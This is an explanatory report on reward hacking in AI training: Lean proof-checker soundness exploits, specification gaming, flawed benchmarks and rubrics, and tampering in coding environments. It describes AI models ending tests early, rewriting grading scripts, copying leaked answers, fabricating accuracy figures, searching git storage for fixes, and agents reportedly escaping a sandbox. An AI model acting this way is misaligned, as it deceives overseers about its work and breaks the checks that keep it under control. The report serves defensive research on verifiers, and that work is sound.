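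Rute suggested the model might have "thought" the tactic was a legitimate step. The published proofs don't show how strongly training reinforced the tactic, but they show that a policy can exploit a checker with a command ordinary users type every day, which takes far less skill than attacking the kernel.

### Flaws found in 2026

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) describes an attack on the process that loads a proof. A metaprogram made a negative number look like a natural number and passed it to the kernel, whose fast arithmetic then confirmed two contradictory comparisons. The exploit also passed SafeVerify and lean4checker, a tool that rechecks compiled Lean files. SafeVerify's developer released a fix within six hours.

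Patrick Hulin found another flaw of this kind in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a metaprogram could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only if it ran in the same process. Such metaprograms already had more direct ways to do this. The developers fixed the bug in the 22 July release.

The next flaw was more serious because it let Lean's kernel accept a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted Lean "disproof" on 25 July, with no gaps marked by "sorry". *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains why the kernel accepted it.

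The bug involved nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways to build its values, and in a nested one the type appears inside another type. For example, a tree may consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle such a type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. Any parameter that played no role in building the original type's values disappeared from the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression in that parameter and use it to prove False. Lean's front end would have rejected the expression, but a metaprogram could bypass it.

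On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug also affected comparator, the tool they recommended for checking untrusted proofs. De Moura rejected suggestions to restrict metaprogramming because an attacker can also write compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject invalid definitions wherever they come from.

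More kernel bugs followed in August, several of them found by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI using the company's internal models. One was in the kernel's cache of expressions it had found to be equal. If the kernel had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal too, even when a direct comparison of A and C would have failed. Its results could therefore depend on the order of earlier comparisons, and an OpenAI agent built two exploits from this bug. The fixed kernel stores only the result for each pair it has compared.

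Another August bug affected the kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition. When the kernel could not finish working out an expression's type, the test returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, which bypassed a safeguard and allowed a proof of False.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits described a flaw outside the kernel that it had found while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. Lean can run a function by following its logical definition or by using a faster compiled version. For a one-byte slice of text at an enormous position, the logical definition returned nothing, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem. The proof relied on native_decide, a tactic that accepts the output of compiled code as evidence. Lean's developers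 merged a fix for a memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch between the two versions within five days.

### How stronger checking works

Comparator was designed for submissions that may be malicious. It combines several defences:

1. A trusted person writes a challenge file that contains the theorem's statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof.
2. Comparator processes the submission in a sandbox that limits its access to files and blocks the network, then exports the result as text.
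3. It compares the submitted theorem with the one in the challenge file and checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It reads the exported proof back in and replays it through the kernel. A second, independently written kernel can then check the same proof.

Exporting the proof as text stopped Hanson's attack because comparator wrote the malformed number out as an ordinary one, and the proof no longer worked. A bug in the kernel's logic can still be exploited after export. The flaws of 2025 and 2026 therefore needed different defences.

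| Flaw | Defence that exposes or stops it |
|---|---|
| Failed "apply?", April 2025 | List of axioms |
| Malformed number, January 2026 | Export as text |
| Hulin's kernel bug, July 2026 | Comparator |
| Collatz "disproof", July 2026 | An up-to-date version of nanoda, an independent kernel |
| Remembered equalities, August 2026 | nanoda |
| Test for propositions, August 2026 | Probably lean4lean, another kernel; nanoda accepted the false proof |
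| Text slicing, September 2026 | List of axioms |

The list of axioms exposed the Trail of Bits proof because native_decide adds an axiom of its own. Many proofs use this tactic harmlessly, though. GasStationManager found it in 11 solutions by another AI prover, Kimina-Prover, and one that o3 examined used it only to count the members of a small set. A training reward that bans the axiom would also reject such harmless proofs, but the policy could learn to avoid the tactic.

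### When a second kernel helps

nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, did not share the bug behind the Collatz proof, yet a week-old version of it accepted the proof. That version had a different bug, which failed to check a type name in one kind of expression. The part of the proof that the official kernel never inspected was something that the old nanoda accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its developer had fixed it, a week before the Lean bug came to light.

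Two checkers therefore help only if no single proof can exploit both. Unlike the panels of model judges, they can fail together without sharing a mistake, because one proof can exploit a different bug in each.

A second kernel still makes an exploit much harder to discover by trial and error. Suppose an exploit needs two tricks, and a policy produces each independently in one rollout in 10,000. Over 5.3 million rollouts, as in R1-Zero's training, each trick would appear about 530 times, but there would be only about a 5% chance that even one rollout contained both. Fooling only one kernel would earn no reward, so training would not reinforce half of the exploit. Independence becomes doubtful once a model can reason about the checkers. Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

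In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), a veteran developer of proof assistants, questions whether independent checkers are worth having. He knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. An alternative design, which goes back to Robin Milner, lets only a small protected part of the program create theorems and doesn't need to store proof terms, which use a lot of memory.

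Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all of the kernel bugs in Selsam's initial batch. This weakens Paulson's objection, although the evidence comes from deliberate tests rather than a false theorem that people had believed. The later bug in the test for propositions, which also affected nanoda, shows that separate programs can still fail on the same proof.

Verified kernels also come with a proof that their checking method is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, the first verified kernel written in Lean. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets Lean's statements and proofs in set theory and shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model there. False can't be true in such a model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False if the set theory is consistent and the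 program runs correctly.

Both conditions matter, and the official Lean kernel also had to check the consistency proof. To reduce dependence on Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to share the same bug, so running both kernels gives good protection against compiler bugs.

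### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written by AI. The hypothesis is a conjecture about where the zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, equals zero. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

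The certification followed four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Loeffler and Stoll had published it in a journal 16 months before the proof appeared (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Experts could examine this short definition without reading the proof, and the policy that wrote the proof had no control over the definition.

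Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Much of the detail comes from Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who ran a series of checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives these results from the day of the release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
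| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | No rejections |
| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche's comparison with the challenge file | Statements match |
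| lean4lean on every module | Accepted; five modules needed a higher step limit |

The exported proof took up 61.6 GB, which illustrates Paulson's point about the size of proof terms. It also let people run separately written checkers without running any code from the submission. When Sutherland posted these results, neither the official kernel's run on the exported file nor the full comparator run had finished. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had reported that the official kernel, con-ron and several third-party checkers also accepted the export, and that comparator and con-leche had confirmed that the proved statement was Mathlib's.

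Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still contained the text-slicing flaw. The list of axioms rules out that flaw, because a proof that used native_decide would have needed another axiom. The proof could be wrong only if it exploited flaws in several kernels at once, including one with a consistency proof, or if the set theory behind the consistency proof were inconsistent. Together, these checks are much stronger evidence than acceptance by Lean alone.

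The checks also produced some false alarms. The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean 4.36.0 gave no verdict because they did not support one of the proof's definitions. The five modules that needed a higher limit in lean4lean would have failed under its default settings. In training, such cases could become false negatives, so requiring more checkers to agree can leave some valid proofs unrewarded.

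### Using strong checks during training

Strong checking may be fast enough to use as a reward. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, with fewer instructions than the official kernel. Most rollouts would be much smaller than Mathlib. But the current export method handles whole projects and doesn't scale to the libraries of over a billion lines that some Lean users are proposing. Checking only what has changed would help, and Lean's developers are working on it.

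To save time, Rute proposed in 2025 using a fast checker during training, running slower checks periodically, and requiring the slower checks for all final results. This would keep false proofs out of published results, but the fast checker would still determine what training reinforces. By the time a slow check found an exploit, the policy might have learned to use it on many theorems.

GasStationManager suggested adding "canaries", statements known to be false, to the training problems. If the policy "proves" one, the checker must have a flaw. A proof of False can be used to prove any statement, so it is easy to detect this way if the policy tries it on a canary. But if developers discard every model that a canary catches, they may select models that recognise canaries and don't try to prove them. Rute also pointed out that a language model may not try to prove a blatantly false statement,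 so plausible false statements would make better canaries.

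## Whether the check measures what was intended

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

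The game counted every point correctly, so a more reliable counter would have changed nothing. A proof checker with no bugs also fails to measure what was intended if someone gives it the wrong theorem.

### Validity and soundness

A sound verifier can still reward the wrong behaviour if its specification is not valid. A specification is valid if the responses that meet it are exactly those that do the intended task. Engineers can check soundness by comparing the verifier with a written specification. Validity is harder to check because they must compare the specification with an intention that nobody has fully written down.

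A specification for a sorting program, and a program that meets it, can fit on two lines:

Specification: for every list xs, sort(xs) is in ascending order.
Program: sort(xs) = [ ]

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a proof checker could correctly certify a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no items out of order. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A program that tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one would still meet this specification, but a list of 20 items has about 2.4 quintillion orderings, so the program would be too slow to be useful.

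### Sorting the known failures

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving its purpose. They had gathered around 60 examples, and Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes them and gives their original sources. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes, mostly about evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms copy candidate designs with random changes and keep the ones that score best, so they optimise a score much as reinforcement learning does.

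The table sorts 13 of these cases by the property that failed. Tamper resistance failed if the system changed the material used for checking. Soundness failed if a simulator or judge got the facts of the behaviour wrong. Coverage failed if running the same check under more conditions would have caught the behaviour. Validity failed in the remaining cases, where even a perfect and exhaustive check of the same specification would have accepted the behaviour.

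| Task | What earned the score | Property that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Circling to hit the same targets | Validity |
| Stacking a red Lego block on a blue one | Flipping the red block over to raise its bottom face | Validity |
| Breeding simulated creatures that jump | Growing a long pole and somersaulting to lift the lowest block | Validity |
| Designing a lens system | Using a lens more than 20 metres thick | Validity |
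| Repairing a sorting program | Returning an empty list | Validity |
| Driving a robot vacuum cleaner without bumping into things | Driving backwards, because it had no rear bumpers | Coverage |
| Learning which foods are poisonous | Alternating between eating and refusing, because food and poison alternated | Coverage |
| Preventing digital organisms from evolving faster replication | Halting replication when the test's fixed inputs appeared | Coverage |
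| Braking a landing aircraft | Applying so much force that the calculation overflowed to zero | Simulator soundness |
| Finding low-energy carbon structures | Placing every atom at the same point | Simulator soundness |
| Breeding simulated swimmers | Twitching to gain speed from accumulated calculation errors | Simulator soundness |
| Grasping an object with a robot hand | Hovering between the camera and the object, which fooled the human judge | Judge soundness |
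| Repairing a program so that its output matches target files | Deleting the target files | Tamper resistance |

Some of these labels depend on how one states the specification. If the carbon researchers wanted the lowest value of their energy formula, the formula worked and the specification was invalid. If they wanted the lowest energy that real atoms could have, the simulator was unsound. The distinction still matters for choosing a repair, because a better simulator would not have helped the boat-racing agent finish the race.

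Fixing one loophole often exposed another. The researcher who bred jumping creatures first scored the height of their centre of gravity, which sometimes produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and got the somersaulting poles. The carbon team changed its model to stop atoms from overlapping, but the next result violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

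The catalogues are good evidence that these failures happen in many kinds of system, but poor evidence of how often, because neither counts the experiments in which nothing went wrong. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and eight of the 13 cases above appear in both catalogues.

Even the mix of reported failures may be misleading, because people can report only what they notice. Suppose 300 validity failures and 100 simulator bugs occur, and people report 10% of the validity failures and half of the bugs. The catalogue will contain 30 validity failures and 50 bugs, even though validity failures were three times as common. A creature that somersaults instead of jumping is obvious to anyone watching, but people may never report a medical answer that is slightly worse than it looks.

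### Listing answers instead of finding a rule

Language models can exploit a weak specification without touching their environment. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of several trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The answer "train0 goes east" only restates a label, but a verifier that checks only the labels accepts it.

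Helff and colleagues exposed such answers by changing the names in the puzzle. They renamed train0 to t1 and train1 to t2, but kept the colours and other attributes the same. They then applied the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. The red-car rule still gives the right labels, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. This invariance test needs only the model's answer, so outsiders can use it on models whose reasoning they cannot inspect.

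The benchmark's hardest tier has 250 tasks. The table shows how many answers to them passed the original check but failed after renaming.

| Model | Solved with a rule that survives renaming | Passed only with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 of 250 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 |
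| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, with longer reinforcement learning | 2% | 7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 |

GPT-5 Nano found a real rule for only 3% of these tasks, but the labels-only verifier would have given it a score of about 77%. More reasoning effort led GPT-5 Mini to list answers more often, but also to find many more real rules.

Helff and colleagues attribute the listing to training with verifiable rewards, because none of the models they classed as trained without it listed. That comparison is weak, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo models trained with verifiable rewards also listed nothing. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the labels-only verifier and one with the renaming verifier. In the labels-only run, the two rewards separated at around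 step 250. The labels-only reward kept rising, while the reward after renaming levelled off about 3.5 points lower on a 10-point scale. In the renaming run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one small model, but the only planned difference between the runs was the verifier.

Even the renaming verifier accepts some useless answers. A model could list the eastbound trains by describing each one in full, for example as "three cars, the first short and red", instead of naming it. That list would still pass after the trains are renamed.

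### Formal statements that miss the problem

Mathematicians usually state problems in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into a formal language such as Lean before a proof checker can check a proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for bad translations in five widely used sets of Lean problems.

Some translations into Lean turn a true statement into a false one. In one problem, M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to prove that N contains every number in M and at least one other. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, but the Lean version uses natural numbers, which have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 1 − 4 as 0. The values of b² − 4b + 5 for b = 1, 2 and 3 should be 2, 1 and 2, but Lean gives 5 each time. The number 2 is then in M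 but not in N, so the statement is false and no policy can prove it.

Other translations are vacuous, meaning that nothing satisfies their assumptions. One combinatorics problem concerned a repeating sequence of letters with a minimal period N. An early Lean version expressed "minimal" by assuming that the sequence has no period smaller than N. It did not exclude zero, and every sequence trivially repeats after zero steps. The assumption was therefore impossible, so any conclusion could be proved from it. A third kind of translation requires less than the original problem. One Olympiad problem requires proving an inequality and finding the cases in which its two sides are equal, but a common Lean version leaves out the equality cases.

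An unprovable statement gives every rollout a reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from it under GRPO. If a statement is vacuous because its assumptions contradict each other, a proof can earn the reward by deriving that contradiction and ignoring the rest of the mathematics. A training set with many vacuous statements might teach the policy to check every problem for contradictory assumptions.

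Automated checks produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. Of these warnings, 398 came with a machine-checked certificate of a defect. These figures are not error rates, because the versions overlap and many warnings are harmless. Exactly half of the certified defects were problems that one benchmark had stored as axioms, which lets a prover "prove" each one by citing it.

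Flawed problem statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems and retested two provers that had solved none of the originals. One then solved three and the other solved two. Scores fell when they tested provers on a corrected version of another benchmark, whose original statements were often too weak. An overall score could therefore look plausible because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

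Language models can help find mistranslations, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Experts can also disagree. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem needs. But Lean's standard axioms include the axiom of choice, which makes the theorem true for infinite-dimensional spaces as well, so the Lean version is true but more general than the textbook exercise.

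Sometimes the original problem is unclear too. Erdős Problem 728 asks about whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. a + b must also exceed n by more than a multiple of log n, and a and b must be larger than a fixed fraction of n. As *Formal Conjectures* (2026) explains, the source gave no upper limit on a + b, which made the literal question trivial. For large n, one can choose a = b = n, which makes both products n! × n!. The corrected version rules this answer out by also requiring a + b to exceed n by no more than a larger multiple of log n.

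That problem shows that a correct proof can leave the intended question open. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an early AI solution settled one version, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that version. People on the problem's online forum then identified the version they considered the real one, and a user asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to it. Mathematicians now regard the problem as solved, a judgment that could not have come from the proof checker.

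### Rubrics that leave out faults

A rubric for open-ended answers can be invalid even if the judge applies it well. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. At regular checkpoints, they measured the share of newly earned rubric credit that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

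The strong judge therefore gave much less undeserved credit, but the answers still seemed to get worse. The panel compared answers from the medical policy trained with this judge against answers from the same model before training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

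The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content. About 90% of their weight went to criteria such as mentioning a fact or adding a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly. Answers became longer and contained more false claims.

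This evidence is limited because models made both sets of comparisons and the researchers ran each training setup only once. On HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end. But about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench rewards inclusion, as the training rubric does, so the test may miss the same problems. A blind comparison by doctors would help settle which judgement to believe.

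*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy gains less from learning a fixed template. All rollouts for a prompt are judged on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. This may discourage some forms of reward hacking, but it cannot add a penalty missing from the rubric.

### Loopholes in mathematical search

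AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical constructions by having language models repeatedly rewrite a program. An evaluation function that the system cannot edit scores each version. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and they describe reward hacking as a frequent failure. In one case, a program defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it. The evaluation function was intact, but it relied on a property that the program could redefine.

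A check on a continuous quantity can also miss violations between the points it tests. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve exploited verifiers that tested a global condition, such as positivity, only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all of these points, but it is negative everywhere between them. A finer grid would catch this function but could miss one that oscillates faster. Requiring a proof that the function is never negative would prevent this.

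Making a reward easier to learn from can also make it less valid. One mathematician wanted to slice all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. Rewarding only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance, so the mathematician considered giving credit for slicing most of the edges. But in this problem, slicing 99% of the edges is very different from slicing them all. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a partial score with a high penalty for each missed edge. This gives the search some direction, although it works only if nearly complete solutions lead towards complete ones.

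The mathematicians rarely got the specification right at the start. An automated critic looked for known loopholes before each experiment, but others still appeared during the search. Bäuerle and colleagues quote one user who said that often, when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". Users typically began with short runs, examined the constructions and pictures, and restarted with a revised score. The programs could exceed 1,000 lines, so reading them was impractical.

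### Testing a specification

Designers can test a specification by having a second person write it from the original goal without seeing the first version. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can then confirm whether the two statements are equivalent. For other tasks, designers can look for responses that meet one version and fail the other. Experts had published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before it was proved, which provided a similar safeguard. But both people may copy a mistake in the original goal. For example, the English text of one problem in the audit of Lean benchmarks swaps two variables, so an independent translation would probably swap them too.

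Designers can also write useless solutions and confirm that the verifier rejects them. A useless program might return nothing or copy its input. A useless answer to a question graded by rubric might mention every expected fact alongside several false ones. For a theorem, designers can try to prove its negation or derive a contradiction from its assumptions. Such tests take little work and would have caught the empty list. However, they cover only the useless solutions that someone has thought of, and failing to find a contradiction does not show that none exists.

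Designers can use invariance tests, such as renaming the trains, without predicting what a bad solution will look like. They only have to identify a change that should not affect whether an answer is right. Shuffling the order of food and poison fixed the experiment on poisonous food in the same way. But an invalid strategy can survive such changes as well as a valid one. Repainting the boats and mirroring the racecourse would not stop an agent from earning points by driving in circles.

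Experts can catch faults that no written test mentions, especially if they examine the highest-scoring outputs, where exploits are likely to be concentrated. In one geology project from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, an algorithm inferred underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. Its solutions scored very well on a standard measure, but an expert saw at once that they were chaotic piles of rock that no one experienced with seismic data would accept. Few errors are this easy to see, however, and reviewers can check only a small sample. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera, for example, fooled the person judging it.

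Experts may also reject a good solution because it looks strange. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move in 2016 that surprised leading players and was pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped Lego block on one spectrum of unexpected solutions and say there is no objective way to separate the good from the bad. Reviewers who reject an output should therefore have to name the requirement it violates. Designers can then add that requirement to the specification or discover that the output was right.

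## Keeping the grader out of the policy's reach

A valid specification and a sound checker don't prevent reward hacking if the policy can look up the answers or edit the checker's files. The evolved program, for example, deleted the target files that its output had to match.

Tamper resistance has to cover everything that computes the reward: the tests, the stored answers, the program that runs the tests, the clock and the record of the score. The policy must not be able to read these, let alone alter or replace them. A policy that copies a stored solution submits correct work, but training then reinforces searching for answers instead of programming. An audit that only compares the submission with the reference solution won't detect the copying, so a low false-positive rate is not evidence of tamper resistance.

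### The path from task to score

In a typical coding environment, a program copies the task files into a sandbox, a container meant to isolate the policy from other systems. The policy reads files, runs commands and edits code there. A test runner then loads the edited code and runs the tests. It finishes with an exit code, a number that signals success or failure, and usually writes a report. Another program converts either one into a reward and records it for the training update. A policy can earn an undeserved reward at each of these steps.

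| Point on the path | Access that breaks tamper resistance | What the policy can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task files | Reading stored answers, hidden tests or later versions of the project | Copy the solution |
| Sandbox | Using the network, or files and memory left by other programs | Fetch the solution, or return a leftover correct result |
| Tests | Writing to the test files or their settings | Make a test always pass |
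| Test runner | Running code in the same process as the tests | End the run early with a success code, or change what counts as equal |
| Clock | Altering the timer or the measured workload | Report a speed-up that never happened |
| Recorded score | Writing to the report that determines the reward | Enter a pass directly |

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) divides reward hacks in code into 54 kinds. Some of these, such as writing code for the specific cases that weak tests check, need no special access.

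The test runner is especially hard to protect because it must run code the policy wrote. If that code shares a process with the tests, it can change things the tests rely on, much as Hanson's metaprogram gave Lean's kernel a malformed number. A safer design runs the submission in a separate sandbox, passes out only its output, and compares that output outside the sandbox. A crash or an unreadable report should count as a failure.

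### Incidents in code environments

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced *The AI CUDA Engineer*, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs for graphics chips to make them faster. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over common operations, but outside users found that some of the gains were false. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let programs avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system used evolutionary search and did not update the models, so Sakana could repair the evaluator and run the search again. A policy trained against the same evaluator might have continued trying to avoid the check after the repair.

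Similar faults have appeared in the environments that developers use to train their own models. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025), from OpenAI, describes two exploits that spread through a reasoning model's coding tasks during training. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) reports that the model also rewrote grading scripts and overrode verification functions. Anthropic researchers found a similar early exit in the company's production coding environments and studied what else a model learns when training rewards that exploit.

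Answers can also leak from a project's own history. Designers often build a coding task by copying a public project, with its full record of changes, and resetting the copy to the version before a bug was fixed. Git, the software that keeps this record, still stores the later versions after the reset. The reset only removes the labels that make them easy to find, and some labels may survive. Unless the designers also delete the later versions, the policy can find the developers' fix inside the sandbox.

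*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models look for such leaks even when none exist. Gui gave eight models from Chinese developers 20 difficult tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, with three runs per task. The sandbox blocked the network, the history contained no later versions, and the models could read files but not change them. Nearly every model still searched for the answer. Some looked for later versions in the labelled history, then in Git's raw storage, and finally across the whole file system. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made such attempts on nine of the last ten tasks. Apart from a package query that one task justified, Kimi K2.7 Code made none on those ten, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gui's baseline, made none on any of the 20.

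While working on a Linux bug, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole project and that "maybe the target commit exists in origin objects!" It searched the storage, the network and the disk, then gave up and wrote its own plan.

Gui interprets this behaviour as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but Gui had no access to the models' training and did not test the claim. Models could also have picked up the practice from ordinary text, since engineers check whether someone has already fixed a bug. Some of the commands Gui classes as most severe, such as listing installed libraries, also have innocent uses. Gui reports that other audits found fewer attempts when prompts named the forbidden sources, which suggests that unclear rules are part of the problem.

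Blocking the expected route may not be enough when the sandbox has flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

### How often models take the shortcut

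*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often 13 models exploit an environment when an honest solution is available. The tasks include cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. A grader outside the sandbox checks the answer, while fixed rules search the record of each run for exploits such as reading leaked answers, tampering with evaluation code, skipping required steps and disrupting the grader.

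In one log-search task that took about eight commands to solve honestly, OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grading data, copied the answer and finished in two. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the submission checker, found that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

The table gives the share of evaluations with an exploit. The harder versions have more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but offer the same opportunities to cheat.

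| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
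| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern matters more than the individual rates. Every model cheated more on the harder versions. When tasks formed a chain, cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the model could not check itself. Both findings fit the earlier calculation for rare triggers, in which an exploit spreads fastest when honest work rarely earns reward.

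DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share the same base model, so the gap between their hacking rates, 0.6% and 13.9%, must come from later training. Thaman regards this gap as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking. But R1-Zero trained without tools and had little opportunity to learn file tampering directly. It also lacked the supervised training that V3 received, which could explain some of the gap.

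Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, protecting the evaluation files, checking each step explicitly and randomising intermediate outputs. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Protecting the evaluation boundary reduced exploits by 41.5% on its own, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%. Part of the improvement follows from the design, because a model cannot read a grading folder that has been removed. The small effect on task success is the more useful result, because it means designers lose little by removing this access.

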